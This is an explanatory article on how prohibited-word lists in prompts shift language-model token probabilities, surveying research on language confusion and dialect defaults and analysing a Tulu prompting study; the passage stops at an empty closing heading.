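# Telling a language model which words to avoid: prohibited-word lists and interference from dominant languages

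## How a model chooses words and what a prompt can change

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People steer these models with written instructions, which often include a prohibited-word list. The list names words the model must not use and sometimes gives a replacement for each. An editor might list clichés, and a company might list the names of its rivals. Such lists usually make the unwanted words rarer but seldom eliminate them.

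The same thing happens between languages. Interference occurs when a model is asked for one language but uses words or structures from a dominant one. Tulu, a Dravidian language with over two million speakers in coastal Karnataka, in south-western India, has very little text online, while its relative Kannada has much more. In *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu*, Devadiga and Chopra (2026) found that models asked for Tulu tend to answer in Kannada words. They then tried to keep those words out with a list. The way a model picks words explains why such a list might help, and why it might not help enough.

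### Tokens, scores and probabilities

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The algorithm that builds the vocabulary uses frequency, so common words usually become single tokens, while rare words and words from poorly documented languages are split into several. A banned word may therefore consist of several tokens, in which case its probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it.

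At every step the model computes a logit, a raw score, for each token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The model turns the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by their total. The probabilities add up to one, and each is above zero. Lowering a token's score therefore makes it less likely but never impossible, unless software outside the model blocks it.

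The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose someone asks a model for a sentence in Tulu, and the next word should be "I". The only two candidates are Kannada *naanu*, with a logit of 5, and Tulu *yān*, with a logit of 2, and each is a single token. Since exp(5) is 148.4 and exp(2) is 7.4, *naanu* has a probability of 95.3% and *yān* has 4.7%.

Decoding is the step that picks a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token, here *naanu*. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so *yān* would appear about once in 21 tries. Most systems sample because greedy text is generic and repetitive, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook. A setting called temperature divides all the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the gap between the two words'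 logits doubles from 3 to 6 and the probability of *naanu* rises to 99.8%. At 2, the gap halves and the probability falls to 81.8%. Users cannot always adjust the temperature; Barolo notes that OpenAI dropped the setting from GPT-5. The chosen token is added to the text, and the model computes the next set of scores from the longer text, so one *naanu* can influence the words that follow it.

### Where the head start comes from

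The gap of 3 in the example represents a learned prior, the model's tendency to favour certain words before any particular instruction applies. The model acquires this prior during pretraining on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. At each position, the model assigns a probability to the actual next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. With the invented numbers, the loss would be 0.05 if a training sentence continued with *naanu* and 3.05 if it continued with *yān*. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside the network, to reduce the average loss.

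The average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If *naanu* filled this kind of slot twenty times for every *yān*, the best prediction would give *naanu* a probability of 20/21, or about 95%, which is almost exactly what logits of 5 and 2 produce. These frequencies alone would explain why the model favors the Kannada word. A word's baseline probability, P0, is its probability when nothing forbids it. Here, P0 for *naanu* is 0.95.

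The amount of text available varies greatly between languages. On 15 August 2026, English was the content language of 49.5% of websites and Spanish of 6.0%, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). Website counts are only a rough proxy for training tokens, but Devadiga and Chopra, citing earlier research, report a similar imbalance, with roughly 90% of training data in ten languages and the rest spread across the other 7,000 or more. Kannada is dominant only in comparison with Tulu, since fewer than 0.1% of websites use it, according to W3Techs' *Usage of Kannada as content language broken down by social widgets* (2026).

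Part of the advantage may come from the lengths of the vectors used to compute the scores. The model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, or vector, called the hidden state *h*, and stores another vector, *e*, for each token. The token's logit is the length of *h* times the length of *e* times a measure of how closely the two point in the same direction. If they point even loosely the same way, a longer *e* raises the token's score. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that in Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, 10.74% of Chinese and Japanese tokens had stored vectors among the longest 5% in the vocabulary. The figure was 0.14% for the group that contained the low-resource languages, those with very little text in the training data.

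Vector length cannot be the whole explanation, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that it is. It does not explain why a model mixes up two languages whose vectors are both short, as is presumably the case for Kannada and Tulu in Kannada script. There, the advantage of *naanu* would have to come mostly from direction, meaning that the vectors for contexts in which a speaker says "I" have come to point towards the Kannada word.

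Common phrases have the same advantage within a single language. After "So long and thanks for", an illustration in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook gives "all" a probability of 44% among four candidates. Barolo describes the wider tendency as a pull towards typical patterns at the expense of rare ones. An editor who bans a stock English phrase faces the same kind of prior as someone who bans *naanu*, though the model has far more acceptable alternatives in English.

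### What an instruction does to the scores

A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may well treat an instruction as the start of a document and keep writing. Developers therefore add instruction tuning, which trains the model further on instructions paired with good responses, using the same next-token loss as pretraining. They then train it on people's preferences between rival answers. Barolo reports that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this type, learned from roughly 13,000 demonstrations, while modern systems often use millions. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens. Following instructions is also a trained habit, added to those from pretraining.

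Many instructions arrive in a system prompt, which is text from the developer placed before the user's message. System prompts can be long; Jurafsky and Martin put the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1,700 words. Software joins the system prompt, the user's message and the reply so far into a single string, with markers between the parts, and the model predicts the next token from all of it. A word ban is just more tokens in this string, and no separate mechanism enforces it.

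Those tokens affect a later word through attention, the operation by which a model combines information from different positions in the text. At the point where "I" would come next, the network compares a vector for that position with one for each earlier token, including the tokens of "never write *naanu*". The better the match, the more of that token's information enters the hidden state, which in turn changes the logits. The ban doesn't change the weights or the stored token vectors, so removing it from the context restores the original probabilities.

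Suppose one instruction lowers the logit of *naanu* by 2 and a more effective one lowers it by 4, with the logit of *yān* unchanged in both cases. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented.

| Invented case | Logit of *naanu* | Logit of *yān* | Log-odds | P(*naanu*) | P(*yān*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 5 | 2 | 3 | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| Ban lowers *naanu* by 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
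| Ban lowers *naanu* by 4 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 26.9% | 73.1% |

The log-odds column gives the natural logarithm of one probability divided by the other. Without a ban, the odds on *naanu* are about 20 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The log-odds also equal the difference between the two logits, because the denominator of the softmax cancels when one probability is divided by the other. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that "logit" means the log-odds themselves in statistics, while in work on neural networks it usually means a raw score that goes into the softmax. Here it means the raw score.

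Log-odds are useful because equal cuts in score do not produce equal cuts in probability. The first 2-point cut lowers the probability of *naanu* by 22 percentage points, and the next lowers it by 46. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) show in an earlier chapter of *Speech and Language Processing* that the sigmoid, the curve that links log-odds to probability, is nearly straight in the middle and flattens towards both ends. If *naanu* had started at 9 instead of 5, the same instruction would still have cut its score by 2, but its probability would have fallen only from 99.9% to 99.3%, too little for a reader of the output to notice.

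The decoding method also affects how well a ban appears to work. Under greedy decoding, the weaker ban doesn't change the output, because *naanu* is still the likelier word, while the stronger ban removes *naanu* completely. Under sampling, both bans make *naanu* less frequent but don't eliminate it. Even the stronger ban leaves a 27% chance of *naanu* each time the model chooses a word for "I". If a reply needs "I" five times and the choices are independent, the chance of at least one *naanu* is 79%. Counting replies that contain a forbidden word therefore gives a much higher failure rate than counting individual words.

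Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, write this arithmetic as an exact identity: the final log-odds between two answers equal the log-odds before the context was added plus the shift the context caused. For the stronger ban in the example, that is 3 − 4 = −1. The identity holds however the model behaves, so it predicts nothing by itself. They also gave models a candidate answer from a tool or a user and compared the odds before and after. In nine models working on arithmetic, the earlier log-odds carried into the result with a weight of only 0.20 to 0.65, whereas Bayes' rule would give them a weight of 1. New context can therefore weaken the old preference as well as add a shift against it. These weights may not apply to banned words, since the experiments tested answers offered as evidence. The identity does apply, and it separates how strongly the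 model favored a word from how much the instruction changed its odds, which a success rate alone does not distinguish.

### Asking for a language, banning a word, naming a substitute

A person who wants *yān* can ask for it in several ways, each of which puts different words into the context. The general request "Answer in Tulu" doesn't specify any words to use, so it can only work through the model's learned association between certain words and the label "Tulu". That association is weak because the language has so little text. Devadiga and Chopra explain their results by saying that the general request shifts the model slightly towards Tulu, but the frequent Kannada tokens remain more likely. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the models' replies and did not measure logits.

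The prohibition "Never write *naanu*" identifies the unwanted word exactly but doesn't specify a replacement. With only two candidates, all the probability *naanu* loses must go to *yān*, but real vocabularies contain other words that can gain it. If the English word "I" is added to the invented example with a logit of 4, the starting probabilities become 71% for *naanu*, 26% for "I" and 4% for *yān*. A prohibition that lowers the logit of *naanu* by 4 succeeds in cutting its probability to 4%. But "I" rises to 84% and *yān* only to 11%, because the softmax distributes the freed probability among the remaining words in proportion to their existing probabilities.

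"Write *yān*, not *naanu*" is a substitution. If it lowers *naanu* by 4 and raises *yān* by 4, *yān* reaches 88%, with "I" at 12% and *naanu* below 1%. Whether real substitutions shift both words this much would have to be measured, but they at least supply a word that the model might otherwise hardly ever produce.

The more precise requests cover fewer words. "Answer in Tulu" applies to every word in the reply, if only weakly, whereas a list covers only the words its author thought of. Devadiga and Chopra ask whether a ban on *naanu* also makes *yenu*, the Kannada for "what", less likely, but they do not answer the question. Prohibitions and substitutions also put the unwanted word into the context, where attention can pick it up. Researchers' labels do not always match these distinctions. The Tulu study calls its list "negative constraints", but the prompt reads "Never use these Kannada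 words. Always use Tulu alternatives", followed by pairs of words, which makes it a list of substitutions.

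## How a dominant language enters text requested in another

In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) called this interference "language confusion" and classified it by whether it affects the whole response, a line or a word. A further category is needed for Tulu, because a reply full of Kannada words can still look like Tulu. Devadiga and Chopra call this "vocabulary contamination". Similarly, a standard variety of a language can displace another variety, as when American spellings appear in a text that should be British.

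| Type of interference | Example | What it takes to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer in the wrong language | An Arabic question gets an English answer | Software that identifies languages |
| Switch partway through | A Chinese answer continues in English after two lines | The same software, applied line by line |
| Single foreign words | A Korean sentence contains the English word "yard" | A check for foreign scripts, or a dictionary |
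| Vocabulary from a close relative or standard variety | A Tulu sentence contains Kannada *naanu* | A word list made for that pair, or a fluent reader |

Foreign words can be correct in a text. Languages borrow words, and bilingual people switch between languages on purpose, which linguists call code-switching. Japanese writers use the English abbreviation "AI", and a programmer writing in Thai still writes "Python". Zhang and colleagues looked at translations from English in which Latin letters could be legitimate. Human translators had used them in 38.36% of cases, Qwen3-8B in 46.34% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 23.29%. The human rate is a reference point rather than a target, but it shows that the right rate is not zero.

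Speakers often adapt loanwords to their own spelling and grammar, but *Do LLMs Know What Luxembourgish Borrows?* (2026) notes that models can also turn these words back into the donor language's form. The adapted word is correct even though it looks foreign, so changing it introduces interference.

Any measured rate of interference depends on which words the researchers count as errors. *TLPO* (2026), a study of training against language confusion, scored models under two rules, one that treated English words as neutral and one that treated all of them as errors. Choosing what to count is harder when the two languages are closely related. Tulu and Kannada share inherited vocabulary, so finding a word in a Kannada dictionary doesn't show that it is foreign to Tulu.

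### The Language Confusion Benchmark of 2024

Marchisio and colleagues, at the AI company Cohere, built the first systematic test of the problem. Their Language Confusion Benchmark has 7,100 prompts and covers 15 languages, including English, Arabic, Hindi, Korean and Turkish. The 2,600 monolingual prompts don't specify a language for the answer, but the user expects it to match the language of the prompt. The 4,500 cross-lingual prompts are in English and ask for an answer in another language, for example with "Reply in Turkish". These are closer to a word ban, since the model must follow an explicit instruction despite the English text around it.

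The main measure is the line-level pass rate, the share of responses in which software identifies every line as being in the right language. The word-level pass rate is the share of those responses that contain no stray foreign words. Because the two rates can differ widely, Marchisio and colleagues also combine them in a harmonic mean. If a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English and one in clean Arabic, its line-level rate is 1%, its word-level rate is 100%, and the harmonic mean is 2%.

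The word-level check looks for English dictionary words only in languages with non-Latin scripts. For languages in Latin script, it looks only for characters from outside the script, so it misses English words in languages such as French.

| Model | Monolingual line-level pass rate | Cross-lingual line-level pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Instruct | 48.3% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0% | 30.3% |
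| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0% | 81.4% |
| Command R | 98.6% | 68.1% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 92.4% |
| Command R+ Refresh | 99.3% | 95.4% |

Llama 3 did not answer a single Korean prompt entirely in Korean. Every model in the table did worse when explicitly asked to answer in another language than when it only had to continue in the user's language. The gap was wider on harder tasks. GPT-4o passed 97.6% of cross-lingual prompts taken from ordinary ChatGPT conversations and 82.1% of complex ones.

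The Llama results suggest that these failures come at least partly from instruction tuning, not only from the amount of English in pretraining. On six languages, Llama 2 70B had a monolingual pass rate of 98.5% before instruction tuning and 6.0% after it. A pretrained model that receives Korean text tends to continue in Korean, but instruction tuning on mostly English examples apparently taught the model to answer in English. Marchisio and colleagues tested this by tuning the base version of Command R. English-only instructions lowered its monolingual pass rate from 86.2% to 77.8%, while a mixture with one-tenth of the data in other languages raised it to 98.3%.

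The scores are out of date. None of the models in the table is current, and Llama's score rose from 46.0% to 99.0% in one version. The benchmark also covers only standardised languages, and Marchisio and colleagues left varieties and dialects to later work.

### Where models stood in 2025 and 2026

Leading commercial models from 2025 rarely put the wrong script into a translation. Zhang and colleagues asked models to translate from English into Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai, and kept only items whose human translation contained no Latin letters. They counted the outputs with at least one character from an unintended script. They did not use the 2024 benchmark because some of its prompts call for legitimate code-switching and its language detector makes mistakes.

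| Model | Outputs with stray Latin letters | Outputs with stray Chinese or Japanese characters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.35% | 0.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.50% | 0.04% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.67% | 0.57% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 1.06% | 0.67% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.07% | 2.27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.1% | 4.5% |

Rates below 1% are low, though still noticeable in a product with many users. They also don't measure interference between languages that share a script, so a model could fill a Tulu text in Kannada script with Kannada words and still score zero on this test.

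Some small open models still switch entirely to another language, which need not be the dominant one. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) placed a Hindi sentence before each of 500 English trivia questions. It was a notice that the sentence itself was unrelated to the question and should be ignored. Llama-3.1-8B used Devanagari, the script of Hindi, in 58.2% of its answers. Four other small models each did so in at most 1.2%. One of these, Llama-3.2-3B, has the same tokenizer as Llama-3.1-8B, so the way Hindi is split into tokens cannot explain the difference.

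Marwah and colleagues reviewed 148 questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly without the Hindi sentence and answered in Devanagari with it. In 120 of them the answer was still correct, such as "Oregon" spelled in Hindi letters. The experiment used greedy decoding, so random sampling did not cause the switch. A single Hindi sentence in the context caused it, even though the question was in English and the model was explicitly instructed to disregard that sentence.

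A model's skill in a language does not reliably predict how consistently it will answer in that language. In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the 2024 benchmark on six models with at most four billion parameters, giving each model four worked examples in a single language and varying that language. Patterns of language confusion differed much more between models than patterns of performance on ordinary tasks. Performance on some tasks correlated moderately with confusion on the cross-lingual prompts, and performance on others with confusion on the monolingual ones, but these correlations were not consistent across tasks or models.

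### Confusion points

Marchisio and colleagues define a "confusion point" as the position where the first token of an unwanted language appears. They studied 15 of Command R's answers to Chinese prompts, 1,500 tokens in all, and found nine confusion points in five of the answers. The model used nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the nucleus, the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, here 75%.

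At the confusion points the nucleus contained 3.56 tokens on average, against 1.61 elsewhere. Entropy was also higher, at 1.228 against 0.356. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread:

H = −Σ p(i) log p(i)

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and rises as more tokens become plausible. The measured values suggest that no token was clearly the most likely and that sampling picked an English word by chance. In one example, the English word "called" was the third most likely token, with a 22% chance. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered Command R's word-level pass rate from 97.2% to 86.5%.

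Chance explains only part of this, though, because 2.8% of the responses still failed at a temperature of 0, which amounts to greedy decoding. Nine points from one model are also a small sample. Zhang and colleagues examined Qwen3-8B and found that the wrong-language token was the most likely one at 56.74% of confusion points. Their definition of a confusion point is slightly broader and covers any point where sampling could pick a token in a different language from the previous one. Greedy decoding would choose the wrong language at most of these points, and in practice it lowered the share of outputs with stray Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%.

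Yet a token in the right language was among the top three at 99.29% of the points. The two percentages match 80 and 140 out of 141, so the sample may have been small, but the result is lopsided enough to count against the idea that the model switches because it has no likely token in the requested language. It nearly always had one, but another token ranked higher.

A right-language token's rank does not show how far it trailed the top token, or how easily an instruction could have closed the gap. If a wrong-language token hypothetically had a probability of 50%, a right-language token could rank second at either 25% or 0.5%, but the gap in log-odds would be 0.7 in the first case and 4.6 in the second. The rank also does not show whether the right-language token was a good choice, since a token can be in Hebrew and still be wrong for the sentence.

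The result may not carry over to Tulu. Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai have far more text online, so a model has had many chances to learn which word belongs in each context. For Tulu, the needed word may be missing from the top three or even from the model's usable vocabulary, a possibility that studies of dialect words test more directly. Zhang and colleagues also sorted tokens by script and put most scripts, including Kannada, into a single "low-resource" group, so their method cannot separate two languages within that group, as they acknowledge. When languages share a script, it may even be impossible to assign each token to one language, because a Tulu word and a Kannada word can begin with the same token.

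### What happens inside an English-centric model

Once a model switches into English, it tends to continue in English. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, measured how much correcting the first wrong token helps. They tested Llama3-8B, whose instruction tuning was mostly English, on the monolingual part of the 2024 benchmark. Wherever an answer switched language, they replaced the token where the switch began with the one that a multilingually tuned version of the same model had produced. The average line-level pass rate rose from 36.5% to 68.9%. The multilingual version reached 96.8%, so correcting the first switch closed a little over half the gap.

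Nie and colleagues looked for where in the network the switch arises using TunedLens, a tool that converts the hidden state at each layer into a prediction of the next token. They examined answers in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese and counted how many of the ten most likely tokens belonged to each language. English dominated the early and middle layers whether or not the final answer was correct. Tokens of the requested language overtook English in the last few layers of correct answers, while English remained dominant in the confused ones.

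This fits the idea that the model works out roughly what to say in a form close to English, then converts it to the requested language at the end. If so, confusion happens when that conversion fails. However, reading out the layers shows only a correlation, so the stronger evidence comes from changing the network.

Nie and colleagues looked at feed-forward neurons, units that each add a small fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by how active the unit is. Llama3-8B has 14,336 of them in each layer. They scored a neuron *v* by how much it raised the log-probability of the token *w* at the confusion point:

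importance(v) = log P(w | state with v) − log P(w | state without v)

The highest-scoring neurons were concentrated in the final layers. The researchers then set 100 neurons to zero and measured the share of lines in the right language.

| How the 100 neurons were chosen | Lines in the right language |
|---|---|
| No neurons changed | 35.7% |
| Most often among the top 300 | 35.8% |
| Highest total importance | 67.1% |
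| Largest drop in importance after multilingual tuning | 77.8% |

The second row is a control, and it shows that silencing 100 prominent neurons does not help unless they are well chosen. Silencing the best choice of neurons raised the average probability of requested-language tokens among the top ten from 24.5% to 36.8%. Side effects were small. Accuracy on a multilingual test of reasoning about pairs of sentences fell from 46.4% to 44.9%, and sentiment classification stayed at about 98%. The gains varied by language, with Korean at only 40.3% and Japanese at 50.0%.

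These experiments support the view that the model could already produce the requested language and that a small part of the network suppressed it. They tested one model with eight billion parameters, and the switches were mostly into English. The best selection of neurons also required a version of the model that already answered in the right language, so repeating the procedure for Tulu would first require a model that answers in Tulu.

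### Close relatives and standard varieties

The cases most like Tulu have the weakest measurements. Konkani, an Indo-Aryan language of Goa and the Konkan coast, is written in Latin, Kannada and Devanagari scripts, and it shares Devanagari with the much larger Marathi and Hindi. In *Konkani LLM*, Fernandes and Patkar (2026) set out to address "language contamination", and suggest that models are trained on too few Konkani instructions to treat it as a distinct language. They trained models on about 106,000 synthetic examples and had Gemini 3 Flash grade the results from 1 to 5. The best averages were 4.40 in both Devanagari and Latin script. But the grade combined helpfulness, the correct script and the absence of Marathi and Hindi, so it doesn't show how often contamination occurred. Gemini models also wrote the training examples, and a grader from the same family may miss errors that it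 would make itself.

Fernandes and Patkar separately report scores for translation from Konkani into English. On BLEU, which rates overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100, GPT-5.2 scored 57.4 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.9. These scores measure how well a model reads Konkani, and the English output is unlikely to contain many Marathi words.

A related language can also interfere with how a model reads a prompt. In *DEEPSEA*, Han, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested models on 12 Southeast Asian languages and read through their failures on maths problems. The word *lawas* means "week" in Ilocano, a language of the Philippines, but "body" in Cebuano, a larger Philippine language. Several failed solutions to Ilocano problems brought in biology or physical health, apparently because the model had taken the Cebuano meaning. Han and colleagues say this was not the main type of failure and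 give no count, so it is only an illustration. They also conjecture that Thai might interfere with Lao, or Indonesian with Malay.

The same study suggests that the problem is uneven across models. Gemini-3-Flash scored above 92% on the maths problems in all 12 languages, so misread words can have caused few errors. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 38.8% on the eight low-resource languages. These scores don't measure which words a model would choose when writing freely in Ilocano.

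Varieties of English allow better measurements, because researchers can pair two versions of the same sentence. More than 30 million people speak African American English, which has a consistent grammar of its own. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes how researchers used 17,479 tweets to audit six open models. Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into Standard American English, and three native speakers of African American English checked a sample of 2,000. The researchers then split each version into an opening and a continuation and compared the probabilities the models assigned to each pairing of opening and continuation.

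All six models found the standard continuation easier to predict, even after an African American English opening. The results were more mixed when the researchers asked the models to choose between two continuations. After an African American English opening, Phi-4 chose the standard version 59.9% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 was close to 50%, while Gemma-3 chose the matching dialect 63.4% of the time. Gemma-3's result seems fragile, since it matched the dialect only 42.9% of the time on a separate set of 2,000 pairs.

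The audit also includes a measure in log-odds. Let L be the log-probability of the standard continuation minus that of the African American English one. The bias score adds the average L after a standard opening to the average L after an African American English opening:

bias = L(standard opening) + L(African American English opening)

A model that adapted equally well to the standard and the dialect would score zero, because its positive first term and negative second term would cancel out. On the separate set, the six models scored between 34.9 and 89.3. These totals show a strong default towards the standard, but they don't show how far the opening shifted the model, since the total can stay positive even after a large shift towards the dialect. Syntactic features, especially negative concord as in "ain't nobody", were associated with the highest scores in every model.

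The opening text in these tests implied African American English without naming it, much as a Korean question implies a Korean answer. The researchers added a fixed vector to the hidden states in four layers, which raised the share of choices matching the dialect by 18 to 24 percentage points, more than any prompt they tried. In a blind comparison of freely written continuations, native speakers judged the altered model the better dialect match in 73.0% of cases and the unaltered one in 9.8%. The model could produce the less favoured forms, as Qwen could at its confusion points.

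Models drift towards American English even though British English has an enormous written record. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms and searched for them in training data. American forms outnumbered British ones in all six pretraining collections they checked and in all 21 datasets for later training stages. Across those 21 datasets, American forms made up 76.17% of 28.9 million occurrences. The British forms were also harder for all ten tested models to predict, even when both forms had the same number of tokens.

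Nayeem and Rafiei then had models write. With a neutral request for English, American forms dominated. Asking for British English shifted the balance but didn't consistently remove the American default. This is surprising because a share of 76.17% means odds of only about 3.2 to 1, or log-odds of about 1.2, compared with 20 to 1 in the invented example of *naanu* and *yān*. The models had also been trained on huge amounts of British text, so a lack of vocabulary is an unlikely cause. If the counts are a fair guide to the models' priors, naming a variety can fail to overcome even a modest preference for another.

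Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, relays the linguist Christian Mair's remark that ChatGPT often reverts to American norms after a request for British English. The remark is anecdotal, but it agrees with what Nayeem and Rafiei measured.

In Ugwuanyi's other example, which is also anecdotal, Maria Kuteeva asked ChatGPT-4 to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English. The model exaggerated the features of Nigerian English and drew heavily on Nigerian Pidgin, which a Nigerian academic would not do in an abstract. A check for American or British vocabulary would have missed this error, because the model had moved too far from the dominant standard.

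## The Tulu experiment

Devadiga and Chopra tested whether a prompt alone could get a model to hold a basic conversation in Tulu, without further training. They released the study in February 2026, and it appeared in March in the proceedings of a workshop in Rabat on low-resource languages. With their full prompt, the share of replies containing Kannada words fell from 80% to 5%. The prohibited-word list was only one part of that prompt, and how much it contributed to the drop depends on how one measures it.

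### Tulu beside Kannada

It is not always clear which words in a Tulu sentence count as Kannada. The two languages have developed side by side since at least the eighth century. Kannada has about 43.7 million speakers and is the language of schools and offices in most of the Tulu-speaking area. For *A Tulu Resource for Machine Translation*, Narayanan and Aepli (2024) worked with about 15 native speakers who translated English sentences into Tulu. The translators found that Kannada or Sanskrit words had replaced many Tulu ones. Tulu has no widely accepted standard, so two language teachers and a poet in the group settled the doubtful cases.

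Shetty, Setty and Vidra (2026) later wrote 60 informal Tulu sentences about legal problems for *Cross Lingual Transfer in Tulu Legal Comprehension*, and these show the same mixture. One sentence, in which an employer tells someone to leave work, uses *kelasa*, the ordinary Kannada word for "work". Another, about someone who has quit a job, uses *bele*. A purist would mark *kelasa* as an error, but many speakers presumably would not.

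Tulu text is scarce, but models have probably seen some of it. Narayanan and Aepli extracted about 40,000 sentences from the Tulu Wikipedia's 1,894 articles, and a 2022 translation competition provided 8,300 Kannada–Tulu sentence pairs for training. Narayanan and Aepli's English–Kannada collection, by comparison, has about 4.1 million pairs. A prompt in Tulu may therefore make words the model has partly learned more likely, as well as teach it new ones, and the experiment cannot separate these effects.

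### The models, the questions and the four prompts

Devadiga and Chopra tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. These models were one to two years old when the study came out, so newer models may not start from 80%. The researchers compiled the test set of 100 questions and answers by hand and did not use it while developing the prompts. The models had to reply in Latin letters with a standardised spelling.

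The main measure was the contamination rate, the share of replies that contained at least one word from a watchlist of 50 common Kannada words. The researchers also measured grammatical accuracy, and three native speakers rated 150 of the replies.

The prompt had four versions, each adding to the one before. The first briefly described Tulu and asked for an answer in it. The second added grammar notes, with pronouns, conjugation tables for "go" and "do", case endings, word order and a 30-word vocabulary. The third put the prohibited-word list at the start, with pairs such as *naanu* → *yān* and *hēge* → *encha* ("how"). The fourth added fuller grammar tables, ten sample questions with answers, step-by-step guidance and a checklist for the model to go through before replying.

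| Prompt | Length in tokens | Contaminated replies | Grammatical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for Tulu only | 150 | 80% | 18% |
| With grammar notes | 850 | 28% | 65% |
| With grammar notes and list | 1,400 | 12% | 67% |
| Full prompt with self-checking | 2,800 | 5% | 85% |

The bottom row gives Gemini's results, and the other two models had similar ones. Across all three, the full prompt produced contamination of 5% to 7% and grammatical accuracy of 78% to 85%. For comparison, the researchers cite a small model that was trained on a limited set of Tulu examples and had 8% contamination and 76% accuracy.

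The prohibited-word list cut contamination by 16 points but raised grammatical accuracy by only 2, as one would expect from an instruction about individual words. *Naanu* had still appeared with the second prompt, even though the grammar notes gave *yān* as the word for "I".

The fourth version added the checklist, the examples, the extra grammar and the step-by-step guidance, and contamination was 7 points lower than with the third. Devadiga and Chopra credit the whole drop to the checklist, but the comparison in the table cannot separate its effect from that of the other additions.

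### How much of the fall came from the list

When the four versions are compared in order, the grammar notes appear to have a far larger effect than the list. But when Devadiga and Chopra ran an ablation, deleting one part of the full prompt at a time, the list had the larger effect.

| Part of the prompt | Effect when added in sequence | Effect when deleted from the full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar notes | 80% to 28%, a fall of 52 points | 5% to about 11%, a rise of 6 points |
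| Prohibited-word list | 28% to 12%, a fall of 16 points | 5% to about 20%, a rise of 15 points |

This reversal is partly because the grammar notes were added first, when 80% of replies were contaminated and there was more to remove. Proportions are a fairer comparison, but they also reverse the ranking. When added in sequence, the notes removed 65% of the remaining contaminated replies and the list removed 57%. In the full prompt, the notes cut contamination by about 55%, from 11% to 5%, and the list cut it by about 75%, from 20% to 5%.

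The most likely explanation is that the parts of the prompt overlap. The grammar notes supply Tulu words as well as rules, and some of those words appear again in the list and the examples. A model without the notes can still find *yān* elsewhere in the prompt, but the Kannada words to avoid seem to appear only in the list. The checklist also depends on the list, since one of its six questions is whether the reply has avoided the prohibited words.

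Sample questions and answers also reduced contamination. In a separate comparison on Gemini, it fell from 75% with no examples to 52% with five, 38% with ten and 32% with twenty. Twenty examples brought contamination almost as low as the grammar notes did. A large part of the fall from 80% seems to have come from giving the model a substantial amount of Tulu, whether as rules or as sample conversations, before the list was added.

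One fair way to divide the credit among the parts of a prompt is to average each part's effect over every order in which the parts could be added. This requires testing every combination, which means eight prompts for three parts. Adding the parts in one order and then deleting single parts from the full prompt gives two of the many possible estimates of the list's effect, and neither is its true contribution.

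The deletion result for grammar also conflicts with another figure in the study. Devadiga and Chopra compared several ways of presenting the grammar to Gemini:

| Form of the grammar notes | Contaminated replies | Grammatical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 25% |
| Examples only | 35% | 48% |
| Templates | 18% | 58% |
| Formal notation | 15% | 62% |
| Ordinary prose | 5% | 85% |

The formal notation was in the style of BNF, which programmers use to define the syntax of computer languages. Ordinary prose worked much better. However, the row for no grammar shows 28% contamination, whereas deleting the grammar notes in the ablation left about 11%. The comparison may have left out other parts of the prompt too, but that is hard to reconcile with the bottom row, which is identical to the result for the full prompt. If 28% is right, deleting the notes raises contamination by 23 points instead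 of 6, and the grammar notes matter more than the list in both directions.

The figures for the list agree better, but not exactly. The abstract reports an effect of 12 to 18 points across the three models. The results tables show 18 to 20 points when the list is added and 13 to 16 when it is removed, and the four versions give 16. The abstract's range matches neither procedure, but every estimate lies between 12 and 20 points, and the three models differ by only two or three points within each procedure. The evidence that the list helped is therefore much stronger than the evidence for ranking it above or below the grammar notes.

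### What the contamination rate measures

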